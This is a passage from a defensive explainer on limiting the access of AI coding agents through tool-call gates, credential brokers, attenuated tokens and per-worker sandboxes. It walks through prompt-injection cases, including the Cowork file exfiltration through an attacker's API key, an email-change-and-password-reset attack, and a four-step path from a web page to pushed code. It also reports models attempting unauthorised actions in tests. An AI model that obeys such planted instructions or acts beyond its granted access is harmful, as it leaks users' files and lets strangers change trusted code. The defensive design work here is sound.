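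All three frameworks let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checked whether the agent was allowed to use the values it passed to those tools. LangChain and LlamaIndex run the tool the model selects with the arguments the model supplies. They may check an argument's form, for example that an account number is text, but not whether the agent may pay that account. A developer can add human approval to both. Stripe's toolkit can restrict the kinds of action and what the login key can access, but within those limits its public code passes on whatever amount and customer the model chose. In the audit's title, "capability" means a tool available to the agent, not an unforgeable reference.

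In a demonstration with a simulated payment service, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prewritten tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain carried it out. The demonstration therefore does not measure how often a model would produce such a call. In a companion test by the same researcher, 12 cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in about 60% of trials on average, and 15 flagship models did so in about 19%. The test environment prevented these attempts from having any real effect.

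The proposed remedy, called ScopeGate, is a program between the model and its tools. It applies five rules to each call:

- The tool must appear in a policy that a person has written.
- Arguments that matter, such as a payout account, must have values on an approved list.
- Any amount of money must be a real number within a set range.
- Calls with lasting effects must carry a key that prevents accidental repeats, if the policy requires one.
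- ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error in the check itself.

No model may write or change the policy, since an injection that corrupts a tool call could corrupt the policy too.

ScopeGate refused the payout change that LangChain had carried out. It also blocked all 48 forbidden calls in a prepared set, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that kept trying after receiving the reasons for earlier refusals. It allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is a small test. A gate that wrongly refused one legitimate call in ten would still allow all ten about 35% of the time. The prepared set exposed a flaw in an early version, which accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount.

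One independent researcher wrote the audit, the remedy and most of the tests, and the audit did not cover Stripe's own servers. Others can still easily check the audit's central finding, because it concerns public code at stated versions. The finding applies to the default settings of three frameworks.

Approved lists work well when a person knows the right values in advance. A list with one code host and one branch would stop the publisher from pushing to a stranger's project. The reader is harder to limit this way because nobody can list in advance every page it will need or every sentence it should write.

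### Capabilities for one task and one set of arguments

Making each capability cover a single use is one way to narrow the gap. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that gives an agent no lasting access to its tools. The model proposes a tool call and states its purpose, and AgentCap checks both against a policy written by a person. If the call passes, AgentCap issues a signed token for that action, resource, purpose and session. In the example policy for a bank, the token for sending money works once and expires after 30 seconds.

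Checking the stated purpose gives weak protection because the model supplies it, and a misled model can supply an acceptable one. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also say that limiting the action and resource is not enough if an attacker can choose the arguments. AgentCap therefore tracks where sensitive arguments came from. The policy marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request, and others as untrusted, such as the free text in a web page. AgentCap refuses a payment call if the recipient appears only in untrusted text, but the payment can go ahead if the user also named that recipient.

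The table shows results on two sets of simulated prompt injections, AgentDojo (949 attacks) and InjecAgent (1,054 attacks). The models in the table, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, are older OpenAI models.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeed, without / with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without / with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% / 5.1% | 73.6% / 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% / 0% | 75.7% / 75.0% |
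| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% / 8.6% | 74.1% / 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% / 0% | 73.0% / 65.4% |

AgentCap greatly reduced successful attacks in every row, and on AgentDojo, agents under attack completed almost as many tasks with it as without it. When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered the completion rate by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points because it sometimes refused legitimate calls.

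The zeros should be treated with some caution, because each figure comes from a single run and both collections of attacks are older than AgentCap, so nobody designed them to get round it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies themselves, from the descriptions of the tools and tasks, and did not change them during the tests. A busy developer might write worse ones. Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o used arguments that the policy had not protected, or values from fields that nobody had labelled. Others succeeded by changing only the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent.

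The source check also works poorly when a legitimate value comes from an untrusted place. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the account number may appear only in the invoice. AgentCap then refuses the payment unless the policy marks that field as trusted, but if the field is trusted, a forged invoice can also pass the check.

AgentCap's most useful feature for the reader agent may be that a policy can stop an agent from holding two particular capabilities in the same session, such as reading private notes and sending messages outside. This would prevent the theft of the bug report even if the model followed the stranger's paragraph. It would also stop the reader agent from consulting the notes while it searches the web, so the developer would have to split the job.

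## How can an agent use a credential it never holds?

The tester can run in a sandbox with no credentials and no network, but the publisher can't, because the code host accepts a push only from a caller with a valid login. The simplest solution is to put a token in the publisher's sandbox. The publisher can then do anything the token allows.

### What a sandbox does not limit

Some firms that sell security software argue that people expect too much of sandboxes. *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, a post by the chief executive of Permit.io, distinguishes host isolation, which restricts what a process can do to the machine it runs on, from authority isolation, which restricts what it can do through outside services. An agent with a token that can merge code into the main branch and start a deployment can cause serious damage without escaping its sandbox. Obsidian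 Security's *AI Agent Credential Management* (2026) makes a related argument about login tokens built into automated workflows.

The argument is right about any worker that has to hold a credential. At PocketOS, the deletion reached Railway as an ordinary request with a valid token. A sandbox that contained the token and allowed connections to Railway would have let the request through. The argument is weaker for workers that need no credential, because a sandbox can keep credentials away from them. In the team of four, only the publisher needs one.

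Both firms have a commercial interest in the argument. The Permit.io post recommends the company's own product, which checks each tool call against a policy. It also predicts that most damaging incidents will involve authorised access rather than a break-in, but gives no incident counts. The distinction between the two kinds of limit is useful even if that prediction is wrong.

### A push without the token

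A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds a credential and attaches it to requests that pass its checks. Suppose the publisher's task is to push a branch called fix-login to a project called shop. A strict broker would handle the push like this:

1. The developer gives the real token to the broker. The harness tells the broker that this session may push only to fix-login in shop.
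2. The harness puts a stand-in credential in the publisher's sandbox. It identifies the session to the broker, but the code host would reject it. The sandbox's only network connection leads to the broker.
3. The publisher's model proposes a push, and git sends the request to the broker with the stand-in.
4. The broker verifies the stand-in and looks up the session's limits.
5. The broker reads the request to find the project, the branch and the operation, such as adding commits or deleting the branch.
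6. If everything matches, the broker replaces the stand-in with the real token and forwards the request. Otherwise it returns an error.
7. The code host checks the token as usual, and the broker passes the reply back.

A prompt injection cannot make the publisher reveal the real token, because the token never enters the sandbox or the model's input. A stolen stand-in token is useless to anyone who can't connect to the broker.

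The broker has to read the request, which is normally encrypted between the client and the service. The broker can decrypt the traffic if the sandbox accepts its certificate, or git can connect to the broker as if it were the code host. The built-in proxy in Claude Code's local sandbox supports neither method, so it can't act as a broker.

Several companies now offer some form of this design. Cloudflare (2026) and Vercel both attach credentials to requests after they leave a sandbox, and Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* also lists Anthropic and LangChain. There is no agreed standard. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposed one, but it was an internet draft that expired in September 2026.

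### The git proxy in Claude Code on the web

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a virtual machine, by default on Anthropic's servers. When introducing it in October 2025, Anthropic described a git proxy much like the broker above. Git has a limited credential inside the sandbox. The proxy verifies that credential and checks the contents of the operation, including whether a push goes to the configured branch, then attaches the real GitHub token.

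Anthropic has since dropped the branch check. In July 2026, its *Configure cloud environments* still said that a push worked only on the session's current branch. Its newer documentation says the proxy does not limit which branches a push can update, and tells users to set branch protection rules on GitHub instead. The proxy still rejects branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch. It also refuses GitHub API requests for projects the user has not attached to the session.

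A developer who relied on the 2025 description could therefore wrongly believe that a misled session couldn't push to the main branch. A rule on GitHub is a better way to set this limit in any case, because it applies no matter which program sends the push.

The proxy also refuses every request to GitHub's GraphQL interface, so the commands for issues and pull requests (proposals to merge a branch) in GitHub's command-line tool fail in these sessions. A likely reason for the refusal is that GraphQL requests all go to one address and identify the project inside the query, which makes them harder to check.

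A simpler check uses only the type of request and its address. NVIDIA documents a sandbox proxy that lets an agent read from GitHub's API but not write to it. In NVIDIA's sample log, the proxy blocks an attempt to create a file in a project.

Some brokers barely check requests. The network secrets feature in Claude Code on the web, for example, adds a stored key to nearly any request for a listed site. Until someone deletes the key, it works in every session that uses the same environment, no matter who started the session. Listing a site also usually lets sessions connect to it when the environment's network setting would otherwise block it. The feature hides the key well but does little to limit how agents use it.

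### Brokers on a laptop

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker that runs on the developer's computer. The real credential stays in the operating system's password store, and the sandbox contains only a placeholder. When a program in the sandbox sends an encrypted request to a matching site, the broker's proxy overwrites the login header with the real credential.

By default, every sandbox can use a stored service credential unless the developer assigns it to one sandbox. Even if the reader and the publisher had separate sandboxes, the reader could therefore use the publisher's GitHub login if its network rules allowed the connection. Docker's suggested set-up also takes the token from the developer's existing GitHub login, so the agent may get much more access than it needs for a single push.

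Docker can also give a sandbox access to the developer's ssh-agent, which is in effect a much older broker and normally does not check what a login is for.

In Claude Cowork, Anthropic keeps the user's own credentials outside the virtual machine and puts a session token with fewer rights inside it. That token can leak because it is inside the virtual machine, but Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login.

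### Tokens that their holder can narrow

A token is safer if it covers one task and expires soon afterwards. The harness can request such a token from the service, or make one itself if the service supports a suitable format.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the service. Each added restriction is called a caveat. The design uses HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a message. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key.

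Suppose the code host accepted macaroons. It would keep a secret key K and give the harness a token containing an identifier and a code, t0. The harness could then add three caveats:

- t0 = HMAC(K, identifier)
- t1 = HMAC(t0, "project is shop")
- t2 = HMAC(t1, "branch is fix-login")
- t3 = HMAC(t2, "time is before 15:00")

The publisher receives the identifier, the three caveats and t3, but not the earlier codes. When the publisher pushes, the code host recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with t3. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

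The publisher can add a fourth caveat by using t3 as the next key. To remove the third, it would need t2, which it can't work out from t3. Adding "branch is main" would not widen its access either, because a push would then have to satisfy both branch caveats, and none could. Each holder can therefore pass on at most the access it has, a property called attenuation. The harness has to keep the original token outside the sandbox, or the publisher could use that one instead.

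A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, such as one that keeps a list of cancelled tokens. This lets the developer end access before the token expires.

Birgisson and colleagues say macaroons avoid the delay of sending every request through a proxy, and the need to trust one. However, only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, since verification needs K, and that service must support the format. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as one reason not to use macaroons, although they can work with OAuth, a widely used system for granting one program limited access to another service.

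A macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who presents it can use it within its caveats. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal published by Cloudflare, recommends tying each token to a secret key held by the harness. The existing DPoP standard does this by requiring a proof made with the key for every request, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. The proof covers the type of request and its address but not the contents, so something else still has to check what the agent is sending.

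### A broker or an environment variable?

A developer could avoid a broker by setting a token only in the publisher's environment and using sandboxes to stop the other workers from reading it.

| | Broad, lasting token in the environment | Narrow, short-lived token in the environment | Strict broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reveal | The real token | The narrow token | A stand-in |
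| What a thief can do with it | Anything the token allows, until someone revokes it | The permitted operations, until it expires | Nothing without a connection to the broker |
| What checks the project and branch | The service, if the token or its own rules have such limits | The service | The broker, and the service if it has its own limits |
| Which tools work | Nearly all | Nearly all, if the service offers such tokens | Those whose requests the broker can read |
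| Extra code to trust | None | Whatever issues or narrows the token | The broker |

A narrow token may be enough for a small project if the code host can issue one that covers a single repository and expires within the hour. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only what the task needs, ideally through a broker that supplies short-lived tokens. Storing a narrow token in the broker instead of a broad one limits what a mistake in the broker's checks can expose.

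A broker is of little use without a sandbox. If the publisher can read the developer's home directory, it can find the original login there and bypass the broker. On Linux machines with no password store running, Docker's broker keeps its secrets in a file that any process running under the developer's account can read.

### Files that left through an approved address

A broker protects the user's credential, but an attacker can supply a different one. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated this in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a preview.

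Cowork's virtual machine could connect only to approved sites, including Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work. In the attack, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The network proxy let the files through because their destination was on the approved list.

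The attack did not use the user's credentials, so narrowing or hiding them would not have helped. Anthropic says it had thought of the list of allowed domains as safe destinations. It now describes an allowed domain as a "capability grant" that covers every function available there, which in this case included uploads to any customer's account.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that reads traffic to the Anthropic API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the caller's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy there because a request from Cowork looks, to its servers, like one from any other customer's program. However, code that gained root access inside the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

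Anthropic lists the case among the risks it missed. PromptArmor says the underlying flaw in Claude's code environment was already known and unresolved when Cowork came out.

The publisher has the same weakness if its sandbox merely allows connections to the code host. A stranger's instructions could include a token for the stranger's own project, and the publisher could push the source code there. To prevent this, a broker has to replace or reject any credential in the request and check which project the request targets. Docker's proxy replaces the login header on encrypted requests to services it manages, but it forwards unencrypted requests with whatever credentials the client supplied.

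### How a broker can fail

A broker can become a confused deputy because it holds a powerful token and acts on requests from programs that lack one. Suppose it accepts a project name from the publisher and checks only that its own token can write to that project. A misled publisher could then name any project the developer can change, as Tymshare's customer named the billing file.

In OpenClaw, a system for running agents, an agent publishes by submitting a request that contains no credentials and no authority over a project. The gateway holds the login and takes the project and branch from its own record of the session, so the agent can't choose them. Silverlock adds that the program checking a request should finalize the request's full contents before checking it, then send exactly what it checked, so that the request can't change after approval.

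The broker should also not give an agent more access than the person it works for has. In Mistral AI's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, the token for an agent's work on a user's behalf permits an action only if both the user's permissions and the app's settings allow it.

Brokers are also new code, often written for one product, like the proxy that failed in the Cowork case. Docker's broker can run a command on the laptop to fetch a fresh token, and Docker warns developers to keep that command's files out of any folder a sandbox can write to. An agent that could change those files might be able to run its own code outside the sandbox.

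A program that stores many credentials is also an attractive target. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway to AI providers, in March 2026. Thousands of companies send requests through LiteLLM, and it holds their keys. The attackers collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. A broker for one developer holds far fewer credentials, but anyone who breaks into it gets all of them.

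Credentials can also end up in the sandbox despite the broker. For example, a service might repeat the login header in an error message. Docker masks some of its secrets in replies but warns that it can't recognise every form of them. Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents* notes that an agent's interactive sign-in to a service can write credentials inside the sandbox.

Even a flawless broker cannot detect whether a permitted request is harmful. SC Media's commentary *After the identity fix* describes a hypothetical agent that follows instructions hidden in a document it is summarising. The agent changes a customer's email address to the attacker's, then requests a password reset. Every credential is narrow and short-lived, and every call passes its checks. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* says a broker reduces credential theft to an attempted misuse "that scope and policy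 can still catch". In this example, they do not catch it because the policy allows both calls.

A permitted request can also trigger actions that the agent could not take itself. Claude Code on the web can use the user's GitHub account to reply to comments on a pull request. Anthropic warns that in some projects such comments trigger automated jobs that can change live systems, and it suggests turning the feature off for those projects.

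The publisher could push a harmful change to fix-login, or a file containing a customer's data, and the broker would allow it because the project, branch and operation would be correct. A rule on the code host requiring human review could keep the harmful code out of the main branch, but anyone with access to the project could read the customer's data as soon as the push succeeded.

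## How should access be divided among a team of agents?

Sandboxes, capabilities and brokers can all give a worker less access than the developer has, but someone still has to decide which worker gets what. In a team, least privilege applies to each worker and each task. A worker's access should change when its task does, and any further access should require explicit authorisation rather than be inherited from the original set-up. Regulators in Singapore and China have recommended least privilege for agents, so far only in non-binding guidance. Several widely used products start new workers with far more access than least privilege would allow.

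### What a new worker gets by default

In Claude Code, a text file defines each custom subagent. The file contains a name, a description, instructions and, optionally, a list of tools. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent without this list inherits every tool available to subagents, including the shell, file editing and web fetching if the main session has them.

A developer can narrow this access with an allow list or a deny list of tools. If the file has both, Claude Code applies the deny list first, then keeps only the remaining tools on the allow list.

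Some of these settings do more, or less, than a developer might expect:

- A deny-list entry for one command, such as "git push", removes the whole shell from the subagent. A rule that blocks only that command belongs in the session's settings, where it applies to every subagent, so it can't stop the tester from pushing while letting the publisher push. For that, the developer has to attach a script to the tester's definition that checks each command's text.
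- Giving a subagent a persistent memory also switches on the tools for reading, writing and editing files.
- If the main session skips permission checks, accepts edits automatically or uses auto mode, its subagents do the same, and Claude Code ignores a stricter mode in their definitions. If the main session asks about each action, a definition can give its subagent a looser mode, though not the one that skips checks altogether.

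Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which a lead session starts other sessions called teammates. Teammates normally start in the lead's permission mode, and the developer can change an individual teammate's mode only after it has started. A teammate can use a subagent's tool list, but in the default display mode Claude Code includes the messaging tool even if the deny list names it, so a developer can't use a tool list to stop a teammate from messaging the others. Claude Code labels each message as coming from another session, and a teammate can't approve a permission prompt on the user's behalf.

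Other companies' defaults are no stricter. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined three frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. They looked for eight protections:

- a record that traces each worker's access back to a person
- narrower access at each delegation
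- credentials that work only for their holder
- short lifetimes for credentials
- automatic replacement of keys
- prompt revocation
- a log that reveals tampering
- access decisions made outside the model.

The three frameworks provided none of the eight features by default. MCP fully provided short lifetimes and partly provided five others, but had no tamper-evident log and did not narrow access at each delegation.

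Dantuluri and Sundi rated LangGraph by running it with a scripted agent in place of a model, CrewAI and AutoGen by inspecting their code, and MCP by reading its specification. The MCP ratings are the least certain, because a second table in the paper gives MCP different ratings for key replacement, revocation and logging. The finding about the three frameworks is better supported, because Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph and none of the three claims to be an access-control system. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells an access-control system, so they benefit from the conclusion that developers need to add access control.

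### Why a tool list divides less than it seems to

A tool list that includes a shell limits a worker very little. One of Anthropic's examples is a subagent called "safe-researcher", which has a shell and tools for reading and searching files. The accompanying text says the subagent can't edit or write files, but it can do both through the shell unless a permission check or a sandbox stops it.

Suppose a developer divides work among four agents. The reader gets only a web tool, the editor only file tools, and the publisher only a tool for pushing code. The tester gets a shell because it has to run the tests. All four run under the developer's account without a sandbox. The tester can use its shell to fetch web pages, change source files and push code with the saved login, so it has all the access that the separate tool lists were meant to divide. The editor can get the same access indirectly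 by changing a test file that the tester then runs.

Tool lists work better for workers that don't need a shell. A worker that can only fetch pages and save notes in one folder can't open the developer's SSH key, provided the harness checks the path the worker writes to. The operating system has to separate workers that do need a shell, with a sandbox for each one. A Claude Code subagent definition can specify a separate copy of the project, but it has no setting for which folders the subagent's commands may read or which sites they may reach. The simplest way to give workers different limits is probably to run them as separate sessions, each with its own sandbox settings.

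### A child's access has to fit inside its parent's

When one agent starts another, the harness can apply the rule that macaroons apply to tokens: each holder can pass on at most the access it has. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a proposed design that they have not tested, write this attenuation rule as four conditions on a parent p and a child c:

- Permissions(c) ⊆ Permissions(p)
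- Scope(c) ⊆ Scope(p)
- Budget(c) ≤ Remaining budget(p)
- End time(c) ≤ End time(p)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". Permissions are operations, such as reading and writing, and scope is the set of resources they apply to. The budget might limit money, web requests or tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). When several children run at once, their combined budgets must not exceed what the parent has left.

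If every delegation follows the rule, no worker can have more access than the first grant in its chain allows, however long the chain gets. A misled agent therefore can't create a worker with more access than it has. If a worker needs more access than its parent has, Sharma and Shah say the system should get a new grant from an independent authority.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) extends the rule to the purpose of the work and where data may go. In its example, an agent may summarise a confidential contract and send the result to the user or destinations inside the company. It can start a formatting agent that sends text only to the user. If the first agent tries to add an outside web address to the formatting agent's destinations, the system refuses before the formatting agent's model has proposed anything. Each grant also has a depth number that must fall with every delegation, so the chain of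 delegations has to end.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a working harness, built by Amazon researchers, that applies the rule by comparing each child's grant with its parent's when the child starts. An agent may issue grants to its children but never to itself. The researchers wrote the harness in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs about a program, and proved that no descendant's grant exceeds the one at the top of its tree. The proof covers records that agents can write, but not a person's later changes to the grants. A similar proof about budgets covers only one round of lending to children, so later loans and repayments would need a further proof.

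### A worked example

Suppose a lead agent has permission to read and write in /work/shop until 15:00. It started with a budget of 200,000 tokens and 50 web requests, and has used 40,000 tokens. It now proposes three workers.

| | Operations and folder | Tokens | Web requests | End time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the lead has left | Read and write in /work/shop | 160,000 | 50 | 15:00 |
| Reader | Read and write in /work/shop/notes | 60,000 | 40 | 14:30 |
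| Editor | Read and write in /work/shop/src | 70,000 | 0 | 15:00 |
| Tester | Read in /work/shop/src | 40,000 | 0 | 14:50 |

Each worker would be acceptable on its own, but together they need 60,000 + 70,000 + 40,000 = 170,000 tokens, 10,000 more than the lead has left. If the reader and editor start first, the harness can give the tester at most 30,000 tokens.

The lead has ten web requests to spare, but they can't make up for the missing tokens. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) compares budgets one resource at a time and allows an exchange between resources only under an agreed conversion rule. The harness also has to check and deduct each budget in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, two requests for 100,000 tokens that arrive together could both pass a check against the same 160,000.

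Numbers and times are easy to compare, but folders take more care. The harness has to recognise that /work/shop/src is inside /work/shop and that /work/shop-old is not, although both paths begin with the same characters. Suppose the lead asks for a tester with read-only access to all of /work. The tester could perform fewer operations than the lead but on more files, so its access would not fit inside the lead's. A harness that gave each grant a single score for "amount of access" could miss this.

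The rule therefore requires a way to decide whether one scope contains another. Containment is only a partial order, because often neither of two scopes contains the other, as with the source folder and the notes folder. When the harness can't establish that the child's scope is inside the parent's, it should refuse to grant that scope.

Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that which permissions count as narrower depends on the domain. Access to a file is narrower than access to the folder that contains it, but a calendar, a database and a code host each need their own rules. Someone has to write those rules for every kind of resource the agents use, and a mistake in one of them could give a child agent more access than its parent has.

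### A division for the four workers

The table shows one way to divide access among agents fixing a publicly reported bug. The time limits are illustrative, and the network column leaves out the harness's own connection to the model.

| Worker | Files it can read | Files it can write | Network | Credentials | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Its own notes folder, empty at the start | The same folder | Public websites | None | Until it delivers its notes, at most 30 minutes |
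| Editor | Source files, the reader's notes, test reports | Source files, except settings and scripts that run automatically | None | None | Until the tests pass, at most an hour |
| Tester | A fixed copy of the source files | A temporary folder and the test reports | None | None | One test run, at most 10 minutes |
| Publisher | The finished branch | A temporary folder | The credential broker only | A stand-in for this session | One push, at most 5 minutes |

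Of the 32 combinations of worker and access counted earlier, this division allows only the seven that the team needs.

**The reader** is the worker that a stranger can most easily mislead, so it's safest to plan its access as if a stranger controlled it. It needs the open web, so it could send out anything it can read. It therefore gets no source files, credentials or notes from earlier tasks, which might include a customer's confidential report. The lead's instructions to it should also leave out anything secret.

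The reader agent has no login for publishing. If misled, it can already send text to a stranger's site through ordinary web access, but with the developer's login it could also change code that other people trust or post under the developer's name. It can write only to a notes folder, so it can't change the source files or its own settings. Its sessions are short, which limits how many untrusted pages can influence each one.

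If the bug report is in a private tracker, an ordinary program can use the credential to download that one report. The worker that reads it should have no web access. Eisenach and colleagues apply the same separation in L3M, where a process that can read private data may not send it. When a step in a container has access to private source files, neither it nor any later step in the plan gets a network connection.

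**The editor** needs the source files to make the fix, the notes to know what to fix, and the test reports to see what still fails. The notes may contain a stranger's instructions, so the editor could be misled too, but it has no network connection through which to send the source files out. It needs no credentials to edit text. Its hour allows several rounds of edits and tests.

The developer should also prevent the editor from changing files that other programs run or rely on, such as git hooks and the other workers' definitions. Anthropic says Claude Code detects a changed subagent definition within seconds and uses it for the next delegation, so an editor that could rewrite the publisher's definition could give the next publisher more tools.

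**The tester** runs code that the editor has just changed, so its access has to be safe whatever that code does. It reads a fixed copy of the files so that they can't change during a run, and writes only temporary files and reports. It has no network connection, so the harness should install any missing packages beforehand. Each run gets a new sandbox so that nothing left behind by one run can affect the next.

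**The publisher** has both private source code and a way to send it out, which makes untrusted text especially dangerous to it, so it doesn't read the notes or the web. The branch could still contain a misleading comment, so the broker fixes the project and branch in advance. The publisher only sends finished work, so it doesn't need write access to the source. If the message describing the change is already written, an ordinary script can do the push, and this step may not need a model.

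This division slows some work. For example, the editor can't look up a library's documentation and has to wait for the reader to do it. Anthropic says teams use many more tokens than a single session, and recommends a single session or subagents for tasks whose steps depend on one another. Fixing a bug is often such a task, so security is a stronger reason than speed to use four separate workers here. A stranger's text can still reach the editor through the notes, because the workers have to share some files.

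### The lead agent

In current products, another agent often tells the four workers what to do. If this lead agent starts the workers and the attenuation rule applies, it must have at least all the access they have between them: the web, the source files and the ability to push.

The lead also receives the workers' reports, including the reader's summary of what strangers wrote. If a stranger's instruction survives in that summary and the lead follows it, the stranger can use all the access that the developer divided among the workers, which makes the lead the greatest risk in the team. Keeping credentials away from the reader achieves much less if its summary goes straight to a model that has them.

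Claude Code reduces this risk somewhat in auto mode, where the classifier reviews a subagent's work and final report before the lead receives the report. An exception to attenuation can also help. A subagent's definition can connect it to an outside service that the lead can't reach. Anthropic offers this partly to keep tool descriptions from taking up space in the main conversation, but it also keeps the service's tools away from the lead. The lead can still ask the subagent to use the service.

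### An ordinary program that hands out access

A safer arrangement is for an ordinary program, such as the harness, to hand out the access instead of the lead. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes one version. At each delegation, a program gives the new worker the overlap between its parent's scope and the scope allowed for its role:

Scope(worker) = Scope(parent) ∩ Scope(role)

The agent doesn't calculate this or choose the result, so a misled lead can't give the tester more than the tester's role allows. But if the lead counts as the parent, it still has to hold everything that its workers need. To give the lead less, the program has to treat the developer's grant as the parent of every worker, including the lead. It could work like this:

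1. The developer approves the four roles in the table and a total budget for the task.
2. The lead proposes starting a tester on a particular version of the code.
3. The program checks that "tester" is an approved role, that the version belongs to this project, and that enough of the budget is left.
4. The program starts the tester in its own sandbox with the access listed for that role.
5. The lead receives the test report but never the tester's access.

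The lead now needs only the task description, the workers' reports and permission to request the four roles. If a stranger misleads the lead, it can still ask the editor for a harmful change and the publisher to push that change to the approved branch. But it can't read the developer's SSH key, push to another project or give the reader the source files.

Dantuluri and Sundi built and tested a program of about 160 lines that issues grants in a related way. Each time an agent delegates a subtask, the program issues a short-lived token that covers only that subtask and works only for the worker that receives it. In their simulation of 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised subagent that had received its parent's broad token could reach all 8,100 possible actions. With the program in place, it could reach an average of 1.5.

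The size of that reduction follows largely from the set-up, because the tokens listed only the few actions in each subtask. Dantuluri and Sundi give more weight to the fact that the compromised worker's reach depends on its task and doesn't grow with the environment. Their program also resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible next to a model's response time.

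These tests did not use a language model, and the program is not yet connected to any of the frameworks. The results are good evidence that a simple program can enforce narrow grants quickly, but they don't show whether agents can finish real work under those grants. Dantuluri and Sundi also say the program blocks confused-deputy attacks, but it can do so only when the misuse falls outside the worker's grant. It would not have protected a confidential report that the reader was allowed to open.

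A program with fixed roles is less flexible than a lead agent that can give each worker whatever access seems useful. If a task needs something that no role covers, the work stops until a person approves it. The program is also new code that has to be correct, though it is much easier to test than a model's judgement.

### Should an agent act as itself or as its user?

A worker can contact a service under the developer's identity or its own. Ibrahim and Li argue that agents should not impersonate users, and that each agent should have a distinct identity and act only when a user has delegated something to it.

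Giving each agent its own account makes it easier to find out who did what. If all four workers use the developer's login, the code host's records can't show which of them made a change, or whether the developer did. The developer also can't revoke one worker's access to the code host without replacing the login the others use. A separate account can also have narrower permissions than the developer's. In the case of the 13,000 leaked screenshots, an account restricted to the company's own projects probably couldn't have created the public repositories.

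Letting an agent act as its user has advantages too. The organisation's existing rules define what each person may open. Ibrahim and Li accept that listing every action an agent might need is infeasible, and suggest reusing these rules so that an employee's assistant can inherit the employee's rights to documents. If the employee loses access to a folder, so does the assistant. With a separate account, someone has to maintain the permissions, and the account may keep them after the employee leaves. An agent whose account can open things that its user can't may also become a confused deputy. Giving each worker agent a separate account is also a lot of work when the agent exists for only ten minutes.

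These arguments are partly about different things. A service can record an agent under its own name and still limit it to what its user may do. In Ibrahim and Li's design, an agent can open a resource only if three conditions hold:

- a user who may open the resource has delegated access to the agent, directly or through other agents
- any conditions on that delegation, such as a time limit, still hold
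- the agent's current session belongs to a scope that covers the resource.

In their example, a user called Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can read a folder of engineering documents because Bob can read it and the agent's session is in the engineering scope. The agent loses access when the hour ends or someone removes its session from that scope, but Bob keeps his. Mistral's token for agents similarly requires permission from both the user and the app.

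Ibrahim and Li support the design with formal proofs and speed tests on artificial data, but it has no record yet of preventing harm in real use. It still looks better than either extreme because it keeps the user's limits and identifies the agent. Many services don't support it, but a broker can partly make up for this by recording which worker made each request, even if the code host sees only the developer's login.

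On a shared laptop, each worker's separate identity also needs protection from the other workers. Dantuluri and Sundi found that a stolen token worked if the thief could also present its owner's identity. Without sandboxes between the workers, the reader could copy the publisher's token and the key that proves its identity, and the code host would record the reader's requests under the publisher's name.

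## What can agents pass to one another through what they share?

Narrow permissions limit what each agent can do directly, but agents that exchange messages and files can do things together that none could do alone. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a problem on Android phones. If an app that can read a user's login details passes them to an app with internet access, the second app can send them off the phone.

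### The team as a graph

Suppose the reader can use the web but can't open source files, while the editor can open source files but has no network connection. The two can message each other. The publisher can push only to one approved branch of a private project. The arrows in this diagram show the directions in which information can pass.

```
web <--> reader <--> editor <--> source files ---> publisher ---> code host
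                       ^              |
                       |              v
                 test reports <---- tester
```

A stranger's text could travel from the web to the code host in four steps:

1. The reader fetches a bug report, and its model includes the stranger's instruction in a message to the editor.
2. The editor's model follows the instruction and changes a source file.
3. The tester runs the changed file, and the tests still pass.
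4. The publisher pushes the branch.

Every step uses a permission that the worker needs for its job, yet a stranger has changed code that other people may run.

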